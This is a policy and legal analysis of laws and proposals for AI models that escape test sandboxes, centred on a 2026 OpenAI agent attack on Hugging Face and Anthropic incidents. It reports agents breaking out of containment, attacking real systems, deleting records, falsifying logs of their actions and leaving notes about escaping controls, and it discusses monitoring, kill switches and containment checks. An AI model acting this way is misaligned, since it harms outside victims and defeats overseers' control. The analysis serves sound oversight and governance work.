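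A prosecutor might argue instead that staff who ignored repeated warnings were wilfully blind, but would need evidence that particular people suspected the agents were attacking outsiders and chose not to find out. Carelessness alone is not enough for the central offence, which carries up to one year in prison, or up to five with aggravating factors such as financial gain. Intentional damage carries up to ten years.

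Victims who lose at least $5,000 in a year can also sue under the Act, but they too must prove a violation, including the intent. The Act bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A developer could use this bar against a claim that it built a model carelessly, but less easily against a claim that it tested the model carelessly.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. A person commits its basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised, and the maximum sentence is two years. A more serious offence, with a maximum of ten years, also covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must still know that the act is unauthorised. AISI's staff knew that their agents had open internet access, but that is different from knowing that an agent would attack a particular person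 or computer without permission.

Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, argues that the attack on Hugging Face exposes a possible gap in the 1990 Act and raises the question of whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. The firm thinks the American Act would ordinarily prohibit what OpenAI's agents did if a human had done it.

### Negligence

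Negligence law does not require intent, so the model's state of mind does not matter and no employee needs to have wanted the intrusion. The injured party has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Without a statutory standard for containment, a court would have to decide what a careful tester does. It could consider what other developers do, official guidance such as the Australian agency's, and the warnings a company received. The precautions OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after the incidents would be less useful to a plaintiff. American courts generally refuse to treat later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

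For a victim of careless containment, the kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle to compensation than the standard of care. Courts in England and many US states generally do not compensate purely financial loss in negligence unless the parties had a special relationship. A model that escapes and breaks into a company's servers may injure nobody and damage no equipment, yet leave the company with large bills for investigating the attack and rebuilding the servers. A court might classify those bills as purely financial loss, so the company could recover little even with a good case on fault. Deleted records look more like damaged property, but courts have disagreed about whether data count as property.

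### The state investigations and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general acted first. By 4 August, 15 of them had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes its agent had left itself about escaping controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Later that month Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama attorney general's announcement, 2026). The legal basis is state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had also subpoenaed OpenAI.

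California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet examined these allegations.

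The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its "unlawful" branch lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, which could still include SB 53. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, and the state can ask a judge to order it stopped even if no individual victim has sued.

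California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. That order may matter more than the penalties. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count violations differently. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in civil penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading marketing communications it had sent. OpenAI's penalties might therefore depend more on how many misleading statements it made, and to how many people, than on how many times a model escaped.

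OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. All of these state actions concern only OpenAI, and none is a criminal prosecution.

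### Export controls as a licence in practice

The federal government has a stronger power that it can use even if no incident has occurred. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July.

Export controls let the department require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreign recipients, including foreign nationals inside the United States. A developer that cannot reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to withdraw a model from everyone. Wilful violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

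An executive order issued the same month had called for a voluntary testing framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the government had created a licensing requirement in practice. If the government can force a developer to withdraw a model after release, the developer has good reason to get approval first. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

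Export controls govern who can receive a model, and they do little to make tests safer. They might affect a developer that wants to send a model to a foreign evaluator such as AISI. But a developer can comply with them while running the model on its own premises in a sandbox with an open connection.

### How the rules apply to OpenAI and Anthropic

The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to SB 53's deception category. The independent investigators found that agents had tried to falsify records of their actions. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception probably does not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than the company's monitoring. It could also deny that the episode showed a materially greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

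If the attack was reportable, the date of discovery matters. OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face on 20 July, but its responders had found the compromised package server on 5 July, and 15 days from then was 20 July. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claimed it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an internal alert.

Anthropic's incidents fit SB 53's reporting requirement less well. Its models explained away evidence that their targets were real, but Anthropic's account does not describe them deceiving the company to get around its controls. Based on that account, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the incidents, even though one model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The result would be the same under New York's and Illinois's definitions.

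Both companies could still have broken their own frameworks, depending on what they promised in them about tests. EU law probably does not cover OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, and the same may be true of Anthropic's internal one. The law is more likely to cover the models the companies sold in Europe.

A criminal case against either company would be difficult. OpenAI is more exposed because some of its staff knew in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, while Anthropic says it believed its sandboxes were offline.

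If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI's missed warnings would be strong evidence of fault, and Hugging Face's main difficulty would be showing that its type of loss is compensable. The organisation whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted may find it easier to show compensable damage, but it would have to establish whether Anthropic, Irregular or both had failed to take care. California's theory against OpenAI is hard to apply to Anthropic because it relies on ignored warnings and public assurances of constant oversight.

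Even a broad reporting duty would not have revealed Anthropic's January incident sooner. The deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, and Anthropic did not notice this one for about seven months. None of these laws expressly requires a developer to monitor its tests closely enough to notice an escape.

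## The case for mandatory testing standards

Existing AI laws set no minimum level of containment. Supporters of mandatory standards want the government to set one and to check compliance before a model escapes. They argue that developers already know how to isolate a test but often don't, because isolation is expensive and mostly protects other people.

### Why developers spend too little on containment

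Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, and Stella Biderman, executive director of the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told TechCrunch in August 2026 that companies know how to build more secure test environments. Both thought the problem was incentives. Secure environments can be expensive and cumbersome, and companies have little reason to pay for them until something goes wrong. Biderman thought they probably would not do so "until they're forced to".

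OpenAI's record fits this view. The company already had a system for monitoring models' reasoning, but did not extend it to its cyber tests until after the attack on Hugging Face.

Isolating a test takes time as well as money. On an air-gapped network, staff have to carry in every software package, and they cannot repair a broken test remotely. The tests are also getting harder to run. A source familiar with Irregular's work told TechCrunch that more capable models need more complex evaluations, often done quickly and at greater scale, which makes mistakes more likely.

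A developer might rationally spend too little on isolation. Suppose, as a made-up example, that proper isolation costs $5 million a year and prevents $20 million in expected losses, of which $18 million would fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face. Society would gain a net $15 million, but the developer would spend $5 million to save itself $2 million, so it has a financial reason to leave the sandbox as it is.

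Competition makes this worse, because even a developer that wants to protect outsiders may fear that a less careful rival will release its model first. Yoon told TechCrunch that competitive pressure rewards "a race to the bottom on safety standards", and he wants controls on what companies do internally during training and testing. A rule that binds every frontier developer removes much of the advantage of skimping on safety, at least among companies the government can regulate.

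Liability could also correct the incentive by making the developer pay the other $18 million. But in 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that regulation works better than liability when those who cause harm cannot pay for all of it or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Both conditions can hold for AI tests. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and no payment can compensate a patient who dies because a hospital's systems failed. Victims may also never learn whom to sue. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January.

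Shavell also thought liability works better when companies know more than a regulator about the risks of their work. That is true of much of frontier AI, and it is a good reason not to let officials dictate how to train a model. The argument is weaker for containment, because an inspector can check whether a model's sandbox can reach the internet without understanding the model's inner workings.

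Voluntary promises have not made up for the lack of mandatory standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a report in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute. As a group, the companies scored lowest on existential safety, and four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey. The institute is not a neutral source, since it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk.

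### OpenAI's request for regulation

Seven weeks after disclosing its role in the attack, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks. He asked for rules that depend on a model's capabilities, including common testing requirements, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for misaligned behaviour.

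The request is less specific about containment. Lehane lists stronger isolation among the steps OpenAI has already taken, but he does not ask Congress to require any particular level of it. His most precise proposal would require a company to give victims prompt written notice if its model, during development or evaluation, got around their security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the AISI agent that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, because the maintainer refused the code.

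OpenAI has an interest in the form regulation takes. Stanciuc (2026) remarked in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. A large developer can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than a small one, so costly rules may protect it from competitors. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. That protects start-ups that stay well behind the frontier, but not one trying to reach it.

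### What a standard could require

A containment standard could combine six requirements. The table classifies each one and gives a way to check it without relying on the developer's word.

| Requirement | Kind of rule | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter isolation for more capable models | Prescriptive if it bans network hardware; performance if it bans any effect on outside computers | Examine the machines and compare the isolation level with the model's latest test results |
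| A check of every network path before each run | Prescriptive | Read the record of the check, then repeat it from inside the sandbox |
| Live monitoring | Performance if it sets a maximum time for noticing an escape attempt | Stage an unannounced escape attempt and time the response |
| Conditions for stopping a test | Prescriptive | Compare the times of past alerts with the times when runs paused, and order a drill |
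| Vetting of outside evaluators | Prescriptive | Ask the developer and the evaluator separately who closes and checks each connection |
| Notice to victims | Prescriptive | Compare intrusions in the network logs with the notices sent |

Biderman told TechCrunch that developers should test such models on an air-gapped network. Requiring this for every model would waste money, since a model that fails beginners' hacking exercises is unlikely to break out of an ordinary sandbox. A graded standard would require more isolation for more capable models, and it could use AISI's three axes to specify how isolated a model's tools, host machine and network must be.

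Grading is circular, because the tester must choose a sandbox before the test has shown what the model can do. One solution is to assume that a new model is at least as capable as the developer's best existing one, and add a margin. The standard would also need to make testers repeat this judgement for each new model, which AISI failed to do before its own incident.

The US government already sets security standards for its own computers according to how much damage a breach would do. NIST, its standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, with separate sets for low, moderate and high damage. The moderate and high sets include a rule to block network traffic by default and allow only listed exceptions. A containment standard could apply the same rule to traffic leaving the sandbox.

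Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, told TechCrunch that testers have to know every "egress point", or route by which data can leave. Before a run, a program inside the sandbox could try each route, including direct connections, internal servers and any stored passwords that work elsewhere. If it reached an outside computer set up for the purpose, the run would not start. This check would find open connections but would not reliably find an unknown flaw in a permitted service, such as the one in OpenAI's package server, so the most capable models would also need a sandbox that skilled human attackers had tried to break out of.

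Ceylan was struck that in several cases nobody noticed the escape when it happened. A performance rule could require testers to detect an escape attempt within a few minutes. Requiring only "monitoring" would not fix the problem, because Irregular already had monitoring in place, according to a source who spoke to TechCrunch. The monitor should use network records that the model cannot edit, since OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions.

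Noticing an escape helps only if someone then stops the run. A government could make OpenAI's new policy a general rule, requiring all testers to pause after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that it was false.

Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluator, each misunderstood how the other had set up the tests. A standard could require both companies to sign a single document naming the person who closes each connection and the person who confirms that it is closed. NIST's guide to security testing, SP 800-115, similarly advises human testers to agree in advance on "rules of engagement", including which systems they may attack. The requirement would have to cover whoever operates the sandbox as well as the model's developer, or it would miss tests of openly available models such as Kimi K3.

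Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the breach until Anthropic told them. An organisation that does not know about a breach cannot change its passwords or look for malicious software left behind. Lehane's proposal asks for "prompt" notice to victims, but a rule would need to set a deadline in hours.

### Guidance that governments could build on

Several bodies have published parts of such a standard. AISI's publications cover the design of the sandbox and internet controls, the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance covers permissions and shutdowns, and the Frontier Model Forum's paper covers capability thresholds. In 2025 CAISI's predecessor released a draft through NIST on managing the misuse of advanced models. The draft focuses on what malicious users might do with a model and on preventing its theft.

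All this guidance is voluntary for private developers, and most of it was written for a different purpose. NIST's controls mainly protect systems from outside attackers, whereas a containment standard has to stop a capable model from breaking out. Someone would have to combine the relevant guidance, fill the gaps and decide which measures are compulsory at each level of capability.

The White House's voluntary framework for testing models is no substitute for mandatory standards. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published the version it finalised in August. A small evaluator cannot build its sandbox to an unpublished standard, and a victim cannot easily use one in court to show what a careful tester would have done.

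Critics object that written rules quickly go out of date, and models are changing fast, as the rapid rise in their scores on AISI's hacking tasks shows. NIST has revised SP 800-53 five times since 2005, and a containment standard would need much faster updates than that. Capability thresholds and monitoring methods will need frequent changes, but the instruction to confirm that an offline sandbox is offline will stay useful even as models change. A legislature could therefore write the lasting duties into the statute and let an agency revise the technical details.

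The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that nobody has developed. This is a serious problem for a rule that requires a developer to prove that its model could not help cause a catastrophe, but a smaller one for containment, because security engineers have tested firewalls and isolated networks for decades. A government could therefore require secure tests now and wait for better science before it sets standards for the models themselves.

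Companies may also comply only on paper. TechCrunch's source said that Irregular's environments are continuously reviewed and tested, including in consultation with several outside parties. If that is right, repeated reviews missed a connection that Yoon thinks a simple checklist would have caught. A standard should therefore require someone to try the connection itself. NIST's procedures for assessing its own controls include examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the equipment. An inspector who used only the first two methods at Anthropic and Irregular could have come to believe, as both companies did, that the sandboxes were offline.

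Even a real test only checks the sandbox on the day of the visit, and a company might tighten the sandbox just for that visit. Unannounced visits would help, as would requiring companies to save the result of the automatic network check for every run. The inspector could then look for runs with missing results.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, proposed a federal programme for secure testing of advanced AI, largely to give lawmakers evidence for later rules. The main proposals from late 2026 would regulate sooner.

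Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She promised civil penalties for violations and said the law would adapt as the technology changes. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, stressed clear rules and an outside check on companies' work. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

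*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Neither would override stronger state laws. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a similar structure but sets no binding federal safety standards.

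The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The draft would separately make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

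This applies earlier than a law that starts at release, but it may still start too late for some tests. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training, before anyone had deployed the research model even internally. To prevent that, the standards would have to cover the environments where developers train and test models as well as the finished models. CAISI might be able to use its power over human oversight to require live monitoring or a person who can stop a run. An explicit duty to contain models under test would be harder to dispute.

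The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the government, would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, in which the threat of export controls gives developers a reason to seek approval.

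A release licence is a powerful way to enforce a standard because a developer cannot sell its model without one. The regulator could refuse the licence if the developer's tests had been insecure. But a company does not need a release licence for a model it never means to release. OpenAI's research model was one of these, so the threat of refusal would not have directly affected how OpenAI contained it.

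Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, most measures would not have begun until June 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. The regulator needs time to write standards and hire people, but Congress could shorten the wait for simple duties such as checking connections and notifying victims.

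Staffing is the most practical objection to both bills. Axios reported in July that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power were already putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Government evaluators would compete with AI companies for the same specialists. Anthropic's first review alone covered far more test runs than a team of inspectors could read.

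Supporters can answer that inspectors need to check only the containment system and a sample of the runs. They would have few companies to visit, and Congress could charge those companies fees, as it charges drug companies to help fund the review of new medicines. AISI shows that a government can build a team able to test the most advanced models. It also shows that the rules must cover government testers, since AISI's own agents acted against real people.

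A well-staffed regulator could still lack independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political staff can influence which tests a company must pass, they could use licences to reward or punish developers. Published standards, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would make that harder.

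### The "kill switch" bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm. It would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

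Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill switch bill for September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills.

The House bill's sponsors say it addresses the Hugging Face attack, but Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the danger as a "deployed" model that goes rogue or lacks adequate guardrails. A model under test may not count as deployed, and Stix and colleagues found the same ambiguity in earlier laws. The attack was serious, but it might also fall short of the catastrophic harm the emergency power is meant for.

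To order a model stopped, the government must also know which company is running it. For four days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was responsible, so Homeland Security would not have known which company to order. The duty to maintain a working off switch could still help, since it would force developers to prepare and rehearse a shutdown. But the switch helps only if someone knows that a model has escaped, so an emergency power depends on the same live monitoring that a testing standard would require.

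## The case for penalties and liability when containment fails

A government can let developers choose how to run tests and make them pay when a model escapes containment. Supporters of this approach agree that developers spend too little on containment because most of the harm from a failure falls on outsiders. They want the law to shift the cost of that harm onto the developer.

Supporters of penalties and liability mainly argue that a developer can learn more about the risks of its own tests than an inspector can. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was in the best position to learn that its agents were using the package server as a message board, and that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's tasks. An inspector with a list of required measures would probably not have asked about either. A developer that expects to pay for every escape has a reason to look for such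 problems and fix them in the cheapest way that works, whether by cutting the connection, repairing the tasks or cancelling the test.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed this position in the most detail. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that prescriptive rules are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but poor at making them look for new ones. He thinks this matters because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable models safe. He adds that a regulator has to estimate a system's danger in advance, while a jury can use evidence from the system's failure.

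The Trump administration also prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify a penalty. The warning came after Anthropic revealed that models under test had given the police a false tip (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

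Weil supports liability but doubts that existing law is enough. He told Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Treating the agent like an employee does not solve this, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs only if the employee has committed one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this is a problem when the "employee" is an AI system with no legal duties to breach. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) therefore calls for changes to the law, so the strongest case for liability, like the case for testing standards, depends on new legislation.

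### What each kind of penalty requires

The table compares five legal forms. The last two columns show how each applies to the two main technical failures of 2026: a previously unknown flaw in permitted software and an open connection that nobody checked.

| Legal form | What someone must prove | Unknown software flaw | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care, which caused a loss the law compensates | Usually no liability, unless the developer ignored warnings | Liability |
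| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | An uncommon activity that is highly dangerous even with care, and physical harm from it | Liability, if a court puts AI testing in this category | Same, but a court is less likely to do so |
| *Rylands v Fletcher* | A dangerous thing escaped from land that the defendant was using in an unusual way, and damaged someone else's land | Liability, but only for damage to land | Same |
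| Fine for harm | A model under test caused a harm listed in the statute | Fine, unless the statute excuses careful developers | Fine |
| Fine for weak containment | The sandbox fell short of the legal requirement | No fine if the requirement is a list of measures and all were in place | Fine, even if the model never used the connection |

In a negligence case, the unknown flaw would protect OpenAI less than it first appears. OpenAI had taken the package server offline after a compromise and resumed testing two days later, so a court could ask whether a careful company would have put such capable agents behind that server again, even if nobody could have predicted the second flaw. For a developer without such warnings, negligence has the weakness Weil identifies. It requires only established precautions, so it gives the developer no reason to invent better ones.

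Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability to blasting and keeping tigers because both are uncommon and can create large risks despite precautions.

A misconfiguration is an awkward basis for strict liability. In 1990 a US federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. A developer could likewise argue that a sandbox with no network connection makes testing safe. The better isolation works, the harder it is to call testing abnormally dangerous. The usual American test also requires physical harm, and stolen data and the cost of rebuilding servers may not count. A legislature could avoid both problems through a statute that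 imposes strict liability.

Under the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a person who brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his own risk. In the 1860s John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill. They found disused mine shafts beneath the site and did not seal them properly, and the water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable in 1868.

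The facts resemble the incidents at Irregular, where a contractor had built the container and the developers did not know it was open. But English courts have since narrowed the rule. The House of Lords held in 1993 that the type of damage must be foreseeable, and in 2003 it confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land and to claims for damage to land. The rule would therefore not cover a model that copies a database over the internet. It is more useful to victims of a containment failure as a template for new legislation than as a basis for a lawsuit.

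Fines avoid the question of which losses a court will compensate. A statute could fine a developer for every outside computer its model enters, even if the computer's owner suffers no financial loss. However, the size of a fine based on harm depends partly on luck, because an open connection might lead a model to an empty web server or to a hospital.

A fine for weak containment does not depend on luck. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, includes penalties of this general form. Large developers would have to follow their own published plans for catastrophic risks and would face civil penalties if they did not, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

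It is hard to define "weak" without writing the prescriptive rules that supporters of liability want to avoid. A regulator could instead use a performance rule and fine the developer whenever an inspector's test program escaped the sandbox. The developer could still choose how to prevent escapes.

### Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophes that did not happen

Ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible. A developer with $50 billion in assets loses at most $50 billion, whether its model does $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Weil adds that after a sufficiently large disaster there may be no working courts to order payment. He proposes charging developers for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that shows it could easily have done much worse.

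He would do this through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

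The same calculation could apply to a failed test. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 real systems. Suppose the owners lost $3 million in total and a jury put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. The punitive damages would be $10 million. If the jury put the chance at 1 in 1,000, they would be $1 billion. There is no agreed method for choosing between those two probabilities.

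Weil accepts that this problem is formidable but argues that regulators face it too. A government deciding how much isolation to require must at least implicitly estimate how dangerous an escape would be, before any system has failed. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers regulation, but a regulator can require an offline sandbox on a rough judgement that the risk justifies the cost, whereas a jury has to set a specific amount of damages.

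The legal obstacles are also large. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. He wants state courts or legislatures to drop that requirement. The limit on the size of awards would be harder to change because it comes from the US Constitution. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. But in 1993 the court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm.

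In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes combining these damages with compulsory insurance for both training and deployment, and suggests that some of the punitive damages could go into an AI safety fund. The required cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer or the developer's investors agreed to bear the risk. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance. It also answers the worry that overconfident developers will ignore the threat of lawsuits, since an insurer would have its own reasons to be cautious.

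Weil wrote his 2024 essay in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in Lawfare that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms and worried that legal doctrine would change too slowly. Weil answers that legislatures can announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, because the expectation of paying damages is what changes a company's decisions.

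They also suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It limits what American nuclear operators owe after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit. Weil objects that a cap removes the pressure to prevent the worst outcomes. He thinks a cap may suit nuclear power, where regulators know how to make a plant safe, but not frontier AI.

Another objection is that companies might prevent the small accidents that trigger lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer could block the hacking commands its models use most often while leaving the models just as willing to attack. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger. The more that preventing a kind of small harm also reduces the risk of catastrophe, the higher he would set the damages for that harm. A jury would then have to estimate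 how closely the two risks are linked, as well as the size of the catastrophic risk.

Weil also concedes that his scheme works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warnings. By his own figures, if only one such clinical trial in ten led to a successful lawsuit, a developer deciding whether to use the system would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be ten times larger to make up the difference.

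The most important gap in liability for failed containment is the case with no injured party. Weil's near misses all involve harm that a court can compensate. When an AISI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, the maintainer rejected the code and had little or nothing to sue for. Only a fine for weak containment, or for the attempt itself, would impose a cost in such a case.

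### The CLAIM Act, the SAFE AI Act and their rivals

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are those outside the relationship between a developer and its customers. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had no chance to negotiate contractual protection.

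Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. If such a law covered tests, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, but not that OpenAI had mishandled its warnings. It could recover only the losses the law counted, which might not include the cost of an investigation.

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would address the main weakness of US computer-crime law, which requires proof of intent. Under the draft, a developer's statement that it never meant its model to enter someone else's computer would help establish that it owed compensation.

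Tests would still produce hard cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but attacked a real one with the same name, so the attack was intended but hit the wrong target. A court should treat that as an unintended action against a third party, and Congress could prevent a dispute by saying so in the bill.

A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This is close to a negligence standard. It suits released products better than capability evaluations, where testers remove limits on purpose and the reasonable limit would have to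 be the sandbox.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley, in calling for new regulation, disagrees with the White House and much of his party. The bills also differ on whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls a core dispute.

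Liability laws written for finished products may not cover tests. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make developers liable for unreasonably dangerous defects present "at the time of deployment", according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A model that escapes from a sandbox has usually not been deployed. The EU's revised product liability directive has a similar limit, since it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim compensation under it.

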